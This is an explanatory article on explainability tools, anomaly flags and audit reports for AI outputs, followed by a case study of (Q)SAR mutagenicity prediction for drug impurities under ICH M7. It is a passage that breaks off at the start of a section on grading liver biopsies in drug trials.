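# Explainability tools and auditable reports as evidence about AI outputs

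## What explanation, anomaly-flagging and reporting tools produce

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that developers fit to data instead of writing out as rules. It takes in features, such as a patient's symptoms or the pixels of a scan, and returns an output, usually a score or a category. A person can follow a small model's arithmetic by hand, but not that of a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of calculation with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) say in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, that no one can conclusively trace such a network's output to particular combinations of inputs. Banks, hospitals and drug makers still use these models, and they have to check the outputs and defend them to inspectors, courts and customers.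 They use three kinds of tool for this.

An explanation tool takes a model, one input and the model's output for that input, and shows what influenced the output. The explanation can be a ranked list of features, a coloured image, or a sentence about what would have changed the result. Most such tools produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has given its output. A decision tree needs no separate method because people can read its if-then rules directly.

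An anomaly-flagging tool compares new inputs or outputs with a reference, often the model's training data, and issues an alert when something falls outside the expected range. The alert may concern a single case, such as a molecule unlike any in the training data, or a whole month of cases. A model's applicability domain is the range of inputs for which specialists consider its predictions reliable.

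A reporting tool takes in records of the data, the model version, the outputs and what people did with them. It produces a log or document that an auditor can retrace.

### Four questions inside one

Suppose a model predicts flu for a patient who sneezes, has a headache and reports no fatigue, an example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). A doctor who asks "why did the model do that?" may want any of four things:

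1. What happened? The answer is a record: which version of the model ran, on what data, at what time, and what the staff did next.
2. Which inputs moved the output? In the example, sneezing and headache count towards flu and the lack of fatigue counts against it.
3. What computation produced the output? The model might add points for each symptom, or it might respond only to a certain combination.
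4. Is the output right, or at least justified? Does the patient have flu, and would a competent doctor accept the grounds?

Official documents do not distinguish these consistently. *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks from the US standards agency NIST, uses "transparency" for what happened, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues swap the meanings of the last two terms and acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. A rule that a model must be "explainable" is therefore ambiguous unless somebody specifies which question it concerns.

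An organisation can answer one of the four questions well and have no answer to the others. A system can keep a complete log and still produce a wrong diagnosis, and NIST warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate. To establish accuracy, testers have to compare outputs with true values on test cases that represent the conditions of use. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) similarly distinguishes between knowing which features influenced a prediction and knowing whether the prediction is defensible by any explicit standard. The paper promotes a rival design based on a network of explicit probabilities, but the distinction holds whether or not that design works.

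### Computing an explanation

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, SHAP, which is built on a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The contributors join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the total changes when it joins. Because that change can depend on which others have already joined, the rule averages the credit over every possible order, and this average is called the Shapley value.

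In SHAP the contributors are features. The calculation starts from a base value, the model's average output when no feature is known, and reveals the features of the actual case one by one. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group that leaves out feature $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. The bracketed term is the change in that average output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

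*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a disease-risk model that returns 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average output, or base value, is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, revealing the fever first raises the average from 20 to 40, and then revealing the cough raises it to 80, so fever is credited with 20 and cough with 40. In the opposite order, the figures swap. Each symptom's average credit across the two orders is 30, and 20 + 30 + 30 equals the model's output of 80.

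Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only this division meets three conditions. The scores and the base value must sum to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters as much as before or more. These conditions concern how the output is divided among the features, and a method can meet all of them without revealing the rule the model follows.

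The formula is difficult to apply in practice for two reasons. First, the number of groups doubles with every added feature, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of groups. For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a fast way to compute the scores exactly, which explained one output of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Second, most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap by averaging over other cases, often assuming that features vary independently. It may then run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a newborn who has smoked for thirty years, and the scores will partly reflect how the model behaves on those combinations.

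LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case. The software first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off, and runs the original model on every copy. It then fits a simple model, a sum with one weight per part, by choosing the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

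$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

In this expression, $f(z)$ is the original model's output on the altered copy $z$, and $g(z')$ is the simple model's output on the same copy, where $z'$ lists which parts are present or absent. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes copies closer to the original input $x$ count more. The user limits how many parts can have nonzero weights, and those weights are the explanation.

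Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts held back from training. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

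Because the copies are random, a second run can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues regard the method as fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The user also has to decide which copies count as close to the original. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME relies on a rule of thumb for this, and that its weights may then not add up to the output.

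For images, the usual display is a heat map, an image laid over the input that colours the regions a method scores as influential. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one from gradients. Let $S_c$ be the network's score for a class $c$, say "dog". For each pixel, the software computes the rate at which that score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly:

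$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

where $I_0$ is the image in question. The larger the size of $w$ at a pixel, the brighter the pixel in the map. One backward pass through the network, the same operation that developers use in training, yields all the values at once.

A gradient measures how sensitive a model's score is to small changes in the input, not how much each pixel contributed to the score. Once the score has levelled off, its gradient is close to zero, even for pixels that raised it substantially. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) presents Integrated Gradients, which addresses this problem by accumulating gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. The resulting pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images, so they depend on which baseline the user chose.

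Raw gradient maps tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes, and in a photograph of a cat and a dog Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that pixel-level maps for the two animals looked almost the same. Their own method works at a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM proceeds as follows:

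1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. Average the gradients within each grid, which gives one weight $\alpha_k$ per grid $A^k$.
3. Add the grids together with those weights and set negative values to zero: $L = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\bigr)$.
4. Stretch the result over the original image.

The maps for cat and dog differ. But the grid is only 14 by 14 cells in the kind of network that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, so a map can locate the cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat" over another breed. Step 3 also discards the regions that counted against the class.

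A counterfactual explanation needs no scores. It states a change to the input that would have changed the output, for instance that a bank would have approved a mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search for such a statement as an optimisation problem. The model stays fixed, the user names a target output $y'$, and the software looks for a new input $x'$ that makes this sum small:

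$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance from the real case $x$. The software raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output comes close enough to the target. It measures distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results, which favours answers that alter only a few features. Different random starting points lead to different answers, which can all be true at once.

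As they acknowledge in their paper, each counterfactual covers only some of the model's dependencies. If the search changes an applicant's race, the output depended on race for that person, but if it leaves race unchanged, we can't conclude that race had no effect. For image classifiers, the smallest change that flips the output is often invisible to the eye, which makes it useless as a reason.

### Identical scores, different rules

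The fever-and-cough model gives grounds for a suspicion about attribution, and two simpler models confirm it. Model A outputs 1 only if two conditions both hold, while Model B adds 0.5 for each one that holds.

| Conditions present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When both conditions hold and the baseline is "neither", a SHAP display would show an output of 1 for both models, with 0.5 from each condition. In model B, each condition adds 0.5 in either order. In model A, the first condition to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. If one condition is removed, model A's output drops to 0 and model B's to 0.5. A user who took "0.5" to mean that half the output would remain would therefore be wrong about model A.

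LIME can run into the same trouble. If all four rows of the table count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each condition a weight of 0.5 in both models. That sum fits B perfectly but misses every row of A by 0.25. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of fit, which here would show that the weights describe A imperfectly. Counting rows near the case being explained more heavily would also make the two models' weights differ.

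Lundberg and colleagues offer a repair within SHAP. An ordinary attribution has to split the effect of a combination among its members, so they compute a separate score for each pair of features. For two conditions it rests on the quantity

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

For model A, this is 1, which leaves 0 for each condition alone. For model B, it is 0 and each condition keeps its 0.5, so the two displays now differ. With three conditions, however, a model has seven outputs besides the baseline, while the method gives only six scores, three for single conditions and three for pairs. Some different rules must therefore still have the same scores.

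The simplest remedy is to remove a condition and run the model again. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) bases this advice on a general result. The result covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores sum to the change in output from a baseline and which treat each feature separately when the model does. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the paper proves that someone using only these scores cannot be sure of beating a random guess about how the output would respond to a change in one feature. A positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature raises the output, nor does a zero score guarantee that the feature has no effect. The paper gives the example of a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had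 no effect on patient survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models. For a purely additive model such as B, the scores do reveal the rule, but only to someone who already knows that the model is additive. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a related result that covers single-case explanations more broadly. Running the model again also requires access to it, which a hospital's engineers may have but a patient will not.

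### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. People easily confuse the two because they judge explanations by whether they make sense.

One of the tests behind SHAP illustrates the confusion. Lundberg and colleagues showed the fever-and-cough tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which the researchers took as support for SHAP because it also splits the rise equally. This result supports only the plausibility of SHAP's explanation, since the participants could see the whole tree and the study didn't test whether someone who saw only "30 and 30" could work out what the tree was.

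In the newsgroup case, LIME's explanation looked absurd, which was useful because the classifier really did rely on stray words from message headers. A sensible-looking explanation of a model that works in some other way is more worrying for an auditor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this among the known limitations of explanation techniques, and add that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

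Faithfulness is hard to measure. LIME's check compares the simple model's outputs with the original's on nearby inputs, but two models can produce the same outputs by different steps. By design, Integrated Gradients' scores depend only on the function a network represents, so two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, even if they compute those outputs differently. Such a method can show an auditor which inputs affected the output, but not how the network computed it.

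### Flags and records

A confidence score is the number a model attaches to an output as a measure of its certainty. Image classifiers commonly compute it with the softmax formula, which Simonyan and colleagues give as $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_c \exp S_c$. The formula turns the raw class scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. It does not ensure that outputs marked 0.9 are right nine times in ten; only a test against known answers can establish that. A classifier whose only classes are cat and dog also cannot return "neither", so it divides the full 100% between them even when given a photograph of a chair. Under international guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, a system without sufficient confidence under unexpected conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a human. This safeguard works only if the score drops in the cases that the model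 gets wrong.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in how they relate to the right answer. A monitoring tool can detect a change in the inputs without knowing the right answers, by comparing recent inputs with a reference sample. The resulting alert does not prove that any particular output was wrong. A change in how inputs relate to the right answer can leave the inputs looking normal. If a new virus starts to cause the same symptoms as flu, a flu model's inputs may hardly change while its errors multiply, and staff will notice only when they compare its outputs with laboratory results.

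An audit trail is a protected, time-stamped record of data, model versions, outputs and human actions. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). This duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers must also keep technical documentation, including details of the system's limitations, training data and testing (European Commission, *Recital 71*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) recommends that the trail run from the source data through the decision to the action and its effect. For a large language model, the log has to store the output itself, because the model generates text with an element of chance and may give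 a different answer to the same input.

### Why regulators ask

Regulators ask for this material because they hold the firm responsible for what its model does. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report financial supervisors' concerns that nobody can challenge a result they can't understand or reproduce, and that an insurer may underprice its risks for years or discriminate unlawfully without anyone noticing. Most existing guidance on models does not use the word "explainability", but it requires documentation, independent validation and monitoring, which are hard to carry out on an opaque model. These requirements become stricter as a model's risk rating rises, and opacity raises that rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, provided the firm adds other safeguards. Draft Annex 22, the proposed European rules for AI in drug manufacturing,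 contains similar requirements.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that, under EU data protection law, the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, well enough to challenge it. Giving him the algorithm would not be enough. It might be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company believes an answer would expose trade secrets, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

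## Discovery: predicting whether a drug impurity damages DNA

The chemical reactions that make a drug also leave traces of unused reagents, by-products and other substances in it. Some of these impurities can react with DNA and cause mutations, which may lead to cancer. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test. Technicians take bacteria that need a certain nutrient to grow, expose them to the chemical, and count the colonies in which a mutation has restored the ability to grow without that nutrient. But *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* explains that laboratories often cannot isolate enough of an impurity to test, because impurities occur in tiny amounts and some are unstable.

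Since 2014, the international guideline ICH M7 has allowed drug companies to predict the Ames result from an impurity's chemical structure instead of running the test. They make the prediction with a (quantitative) structure–activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, model. ICH M7 was the first international guideline to let such predictions replace a biological experiment in judging effects on human health.

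The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) sets out when a prediction is enough. If patients would consume at most 1 mg of the impurity a day and two suitable models both predict that it does not cause mutations, the company need not do further genetic testing. If a model finds a structural alert, a fragment that chemists associate with mutations, the company can run an Ames test or keep the impurity below a strict limit. That limit is usually 1.5 micrograms a day for a medicine that people take for more than ten years. An Ames result overrides the prediction, whether the result is positive or negative.

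The guideline sorts impurities into five classes. Classes 1 and 2 are known mutagens. Class 3 impurities have an alert and no test data. Class 4 impurities share their alert with the drug, or a related compound, that has tested negative. Class 5 impurities have no alert, or enough evidence to dismiss one. Most disputes over predictions are about whether an impurity belongs in class 3 or class 5.

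### Two models and a reviewer

M7 calls for one model built on expert rules and one built by statistics. In a rule-based program such as Derek Nexus, chemists write the alerts and record the reaction they think is responsible, examples and known exceptions. In a statistical program such as Sarah Nexus, an algorithm looks for patterns in a large set of Ames results. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020), who work for Lhasa Limited, the company that sells both programs, describe the strengths of each in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*. Rule writers can draw on chemical theory and confidential data, and an algorithm can pick up trends that no expert has noticed. Each model is meant to catch some of the other's mistakes, so a cautious user treats a positive from either as a positive overall.

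In *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018) collected the two models' predictions for 15,886 chemicals from companies' private files, most of which the model developers had not used. About 17% of the chemicals were mutagenic. The share was about 60% where both models gave a clear positive and about 8% where both gave a clear negative. Two clear negatives therefore roughly halve the risk relative to the whole collection. I would not call that proof of safety, but these figures are for the models alone, before any expert review.

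The expert reviewer checks what evidence supports each prediction and whether it applies to the molecule in question. One of Foster and colleagues' examples, compound 11, contains an *N*-methylol group, which can release formaldehyde. Derek Nexus detected the group. Sarah Nexus predicted a negative result with 58% confidence, a score that corresponds to about 75% accuracy, but its training examples included no *N*-methylols, and its prediction was based on other parts of the molecule. The reviewers disregarded that prediction and chose class 3, and the Ames result was positive.

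Sarah Nexus made the opposite mistake with compound 4, returning a weak positive because some similar chemicals in its training data were mutagens. Those mutagens contained aromatic amine or nitro groups, which compound 4 lacks, and the most similar chemical had tested negative. The reviewers chose class 5, and the Ames test was negative.

Workshop organisers picked 17 compounds for which they expected ambiguous predictions. The two programs together were right on 5 of them, and the reviewers were right on 11. That is a small sample of hard cases, and the reviewers were judging their own company's software. Experts change fewer results in routine work. Amberg and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed predictions for 519 impurities in 2016 and 2017, the experts' conclusion matched the models' combined result 87% of the time. The experts changed 2.1%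 of the negatives to positive and 4.2% of the positives to negative. Of the undecided results, they changed 61% to negative and 11% to positive, and left 28% undecided.

### Molecules outside the domain

A statistical model may return an "out-of-domain" result instead of a prediction when a molecule contains a fragment that none of its training chemicals had. Among impurities in drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18% had an out-of-domain result. According to Amberg and colleagues, companies resolved 70% of such cases with expert knowledge and 6% with another model. The companies tested or controlled the impurity in 21% of cases and did nothing further in 3%.

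Under the European Medicines Agency's answers, a company can't put an impurity in class 5 based only on one negative and one out-of-domain result. The reviewer also has to provide Ames data on similar chemicals, examine whether the structure could react with DNA, or get a prediction from another validated model of the same type. Amberg and colleagues describe two phosphorus impurities that were outside a statistical model's domain. The reviewers assigned both impurities to class 5 because two similar chemicals, triphenylphosphine and its oxide, had tested negative.

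The agency also considers it unlikely that a mutagen would fall outside the domain, because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA. Foster and colleagues' compound 19 is an exception. It has a nitrogen atom bonded to fluorine and to two sulfonyl groups, a combination missing from both programs' reference data. Derek Nexus returned a negative with a warning about the unfamiliar feature, and Sarah Nexus returned "outside domain". The reviewers found no test data on the group, but they knew that the compound is used to transfer fluorine to other molecules, so it might well react with DNA too. They assigned it to class 3, and the Ames result was positive. Anyone who had relied on the "negative" and ignored the warnings would have passed a mutagen, though one case can't establish how often mutagens fall outside the domain.

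### The two report forms

Regulators need a way to check all this without redoing it. Since 2004 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has had five principles for judging a (Q)SAR model. Developers use them to describe their models in a form called the (Q)SAR Model Reporting Format (QMRF). A company following M7 must supply this form if a regulator asks for it, which regulators are most likely to do when the model is in-house or unfamiliar.

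| QMRF section | What the developer enters | OECD principle, as M7 applies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifier | Model name, related models, software | None |
| 2. General information | Authors, developers, dates, updates, references, whether the model is proprietary, other QMRFs for it | None |
| 3. Endpoint | Species, property predicted, units, test protocol, data quality | A defined endpoint: Ames results from the standard OECD protocol |
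| 4. Algorithm | Type of model, explicit algorithm, input properties and how the developer chose them, software, ratio of chemicals to inputs | An unambiguous algorithm: disclosed, and clearly either rule-based or statistical |
| 5. Applicability domain | Description, method, software, limits | A defined domain: users get a warning when the model has too little information |
| 6. Internal validation | Training data, preparation of the data, fit, results of cross-validation and similar checks | Measures of fit and robustness: evidence against over-fitting |
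| 7. External validation | Test data, how the developer chose them, results, assessment | Measures of predictivity: performance on new chemicals |
| 8. Mechanism | Mechanistic basis, and whether the developer assumed it beforehand or inferred it afterwards | A mechanistic interpretation: enough information to judge relevance |
| 9. Miscellaneous | Comments, bibliography, supporting files | None |

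The OECD's fifth principle asks for a mechanistic interpretation only "if possible", and some developers don't give one. Sarimveis, Tsiros and Savvas (2024), in *Random Forest Regressor model for zeta potential of engineered nanomaterials*, filled in the form for a model that predicts an electrical property of tiny particles. They entered "NA" in all three mechanism fields, and also under experimental protocol and goodness of fit. Under external validation, they described a test set of 18 materials as large. The form doesn't prevent this, but an assessor can easily find the gaps in it.

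A good model can still give a bad prediction for a particular molecule. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore added four principles for single predictions: the input must be correct, the substance must lie within the domain, the prediction must be reliable and the outcome must suit the regulatory purpose. The matching form is the QPRF, or (Q)SAR Prediction Reporting Format. Its older version has four parts:

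1. Substance: the identity and structure of the chemical.
2. General information: the date of the form and its author's contact details.
3. Prediction: the endpoint, algorithm, applicability domain, uncertainty and mechanism.
4. Adequacy: whether the prediction is good enough for the decision, or needs other evidence beside it.

According to the template on the website of Cefas, a British government science agency, users should always pair a QPRF with the QMRF for the same model. Worth, who co-wrote a European Commission manual on a database of QMRFs, describes adequacy as partly a policy decision because it depends on the consequences of being wrong.

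The OECD revised the QPRF in 2023 to follow the four new principles. For each item on a checklist, an assessor decides whether the prediction meets it and rates the uncertainty as low, medium or high. An undocumented item counts as high uncertainty unless someone justifies it. Predictions with low or medium overall uncertainty are normally acceptable, though each authority can set its own threshold.

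### One molecule from alert to report

Foster and colleagues' compound 1 shows what goes into these forms. It is an aromatic amide with a bromine atom opposite the amide group on the ring. Derek Nexus matched it to the alert "Aromatic amine or amide" and returned a positive. According to the notes on the alert, metabolism turns such an amide into an amine, and two further steps produce a nitrenium ion, a highly reactive particle that attacks DNA. Some amines are harmless, according to the same notes, when the ring carries groups that pull electrons away. Compound 1 narrowly missed the formal exception, but bromine is such a group.

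Sarah Nexus gave a negative prediction, with 40% confidence. In the alert's mechanism, the amine does the damage, so the reviewers then checked whether the expected amine, 2-bromo-5-aminobenzoic acid, was a mutagen. Sarah Nexus predicted negative again, with 31% confidence. The reviewers also found Ames results for two close relatives in its training data. Both 4-bromoaniline, which has the bromine, and 3-aminobenzoic acid, which has the acid group, had tested negative in several bacterial strains.

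This is how the evidence would look under the four prediction principles. The arrangement is illustrative, but the contents are Foster and colleagues'.

| Principle | Derek Nexus: positive | Sarah Nexus: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct input | Structure of compound 1; version 6.0.1; mutagenicity in bacteria | Structure of compound 1; version 3.0.0; default settings |
| Within the domain | Matches a known alert, close to an exception | Yes; the program gave a prediction |
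| Reliable | Known mechanism, but the notes cast doubt on this case | 40% confidence, or about 70% accuracy; two close relatives tested negative |
| Fit for purpose | Predicts the Ames result; M7 also needs a statistical model | Predicts the Ames result; M7 also needs a rule-based model |

Neither column is conclusive on its own, so the company must also explain how it combined them. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds a third form for this purpose, the (Q)SAR Result Reporting Format (QRRF). For compound 1, the conclusion might read: "Class 5. The alert depends on conversion to an amine, and tested relatives of that amine are not mutagenic." The later Ames result was negative, which confirmed the reviewers' conclusion.

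An auditor can also see where the argument is weakest. Each related compound has only one of the amine's two extra groups, so the reviewers had to assume that the bromine and the acid have no additional effect when combined. The only evidence on the combination is the prediction with 31% confidence.

The version numbers matter as well, because a regulator who reruns an old prediction may get a different answer and, without the version number, can't tell whether an update or an error caused the difference. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues note in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* that developers typically release new versions every year, while a drug takes six or seven years to reach registration.

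### Networks that colour atoms

Chemists also use neural networks to predict what a molecule will do, mostly to decide which compounds are worth making. The FDA's draft guidance on AI does not cover this stage. The networks have no written alerts, so the usual substitute is a drawing of the molecule in which colours mark the atoms that a feature attribution method scores as important.

Lamens and Bajorath (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research*, describe a common way to picture how each atom in a molecule affects a model's prediction. The model receives a list of small atom groupings that the molecule does or does not contain. Software computes a SHAP value for each grouping and assigns it to the atoms involved, adding the values where groupings overlap. It then colours atoms red if they support the prediction and blue if they oppose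 it. The absence of a grouping can also raise or lower a prediction, but the picture can't show this part of the explanation because there is no atom to colour.

The colours can also depend on the software. Lamens and Bajorath used two versions of SHAP to explain one network's correct prediction for one compound. A ring in the molecule supported the prediction in one explanation and opposed it in the other. Nobody could tell which was right, because there was no independent record of what the network had used.

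*Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) points out that real data sets rarely help to check an explanation, because they label whole molecules rather than atoms. An alternative is to check whether chemists already consider the top-scoring fragment important. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) uses a score of this kind and correctly calls it plausibility.

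### Benchmarks with a known answer

To test faithfulness, researchers need a task where they know which atoms are responsible. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) set seven tasks with explicit rules on 50,000 real molecules, such as detecting whether a molecule contains boron, an indole (a particular pair of fused rings) or any of 480 patterns known to disrupt laboratory screens. They trained graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and bonds as links and repeatedly update each atom with information from its neighbours. The best type of network scored above 92% on every task.

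They then graded the explanation methods separately on molecules with and without the pattern. For molecules with it, the score is the chance that a responsible atom outranks another atom in the same molecule, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For molecules without it, the score is the share in which no atom stands out, which is the correct result when there is no pattern to find.

The obvious weakness is that a trained network may have learned some other rule. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting every weight by hand in 14 networks, each of which detects one fragment. Tests on millions of real molecules found no errors. If the colours are wrong here, the explanation method is at fault. Each network has two versions, which differ in their final step. Version 1 takes the strongest signal from any atom, and version 2 combines the signals into an output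 of 0 or 1.

| Method | B-XAIC, pattern present | B-XAIC, pattern absent | WOMBAT, version 1 | WOMBAT, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Raw gradients | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.534 | 0.536 |

The WOMBAT columns cover only molecules that contain the fragment. SubgraphX searches for influential groups of atoms, and GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the molecule that preserves the output.

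The score for raw gradients falls from 0.972 on version 1 to chance on version 2, even though only the final step differs, because version 2's output has levelled off at 1. On version 1, if a molecule contains the fragment twice, the gradient marks only one copy.

On average across the B-XAIC tasks, Integrated Gradients made at least one atom stand out in about six out of ten molecules that contained no pattern to find. The methods that WOMBAT tested on molecules without the fragment were almost perfect, with a single failure by one method in 140,000 examples. The results probably differ because a hand-built network does not respond when its fragment is missing, whereas a trained one still responds slightly to many kinds of atoms. Some of the unwanted highlighting may therefore accurately reflect how the trained network behaves. Either way, a chemist who takes a red atom for a warning will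 often be wrong.

Matuszek and colleagues also built two networks that detect the same fragment, a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and give identical predictions for real molecules. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for the ordinary network, but in only 7.6% of molecules for the other, which passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. The scores differ because the method fades each molecule in from nothing, and the two networks respond differently to half-faded atoms, which don't exist in chemistry. The rule that Integrated Gradients gives equal scores to networks with equal outputs still holds, because it requires the outputs to match on these half-faded inputs too.

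Neither benchmark is a ranking of explainability tools. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using theirs as one, and say that it can't show how often these failures occur in trained networks. None of their 14 fragments contains a ring, so their benchmark doesn't cover the aromatic amines and amides that triggered compound 1's alert.

### What an alert adds, and what the laboratory can check

When Derek Nexus returns a positive, the alert is part of the computation that produced the result, so nobody has to estimate which fragment mattered. An alert is also a general claim about a family of molecules, with a mechanism and exceptions that a reviewer can look up and dispute. The reviewers of compound 1 used the mechanism to decide which amine to investigate. Coloring the nitrogen atom red would have marked the same spot but given them no mechanism to investigate.

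Alerts can still be wrong. Derek Nexus was wrong on 9 of the 17 difficult compounds, and its alert for compound 1 was a false alarm. The advantage is that a reviewer could find out why it was wrong.

Defenders of atom colouring can reply that chemists don't need to know the mechanism in advance, because they can make the molecule without the coloured fragment and test it. This is a good reply in drug design, where a colouring that suggests a useful experiment is worth having even if it misrepresents the model. Lamens and Bajorath describe a model that predicted a compound would block one enzyme, and predicted different targets when the software swapped one chemical group for another. Chemists can make those variants and test the predictions.

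The reply is much weaker for impurities. Companies use the prediction largely because testing is slow, costly or impossible. If they do manage to run an Ames test, its result replaces the prediction, leaving little to explain.

Suppose the chemists remove the red fragment and the mutations stop. This shows that the fragment contributes to mutations in bacteria, but the model may have relied on a different fragment that usually occurs alongside it. If so, the model will fail on the first molecule that contains only one of the two. To learn what the model used, someone has to change the molecule on the computer and run the model again.

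Proszewska and colleagues replaced the atoms that were supposed to explain the network's answer with carbon. For boron, the network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, dropped from 99.8 to 0. For the patterns that disrupt laboratory screens, it dropped only from 94 to 40, so the network could still recognise many of those molecules without the original atoms.

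## Development: scoring liver biopsies in drug trials

When experts disagree about an impurity, an Ames test can settle the matter. Some measurements in drug trials have no such test behind them, and the grading of liver biopsies is one. The disease in question is MASH, short for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis, in which fat builds up in the liver and the tissue becomes inflamed and scarred. Older documents call it NASH. Doctors in a trial take a small piece of the patient's liver before treatment and another one later, and a pathologist grades four features:

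- steatosis, or fat, from 0 to 3
- lobular inflammation, from 0 to 3
- ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2
- fibrosis, or scarring, from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis

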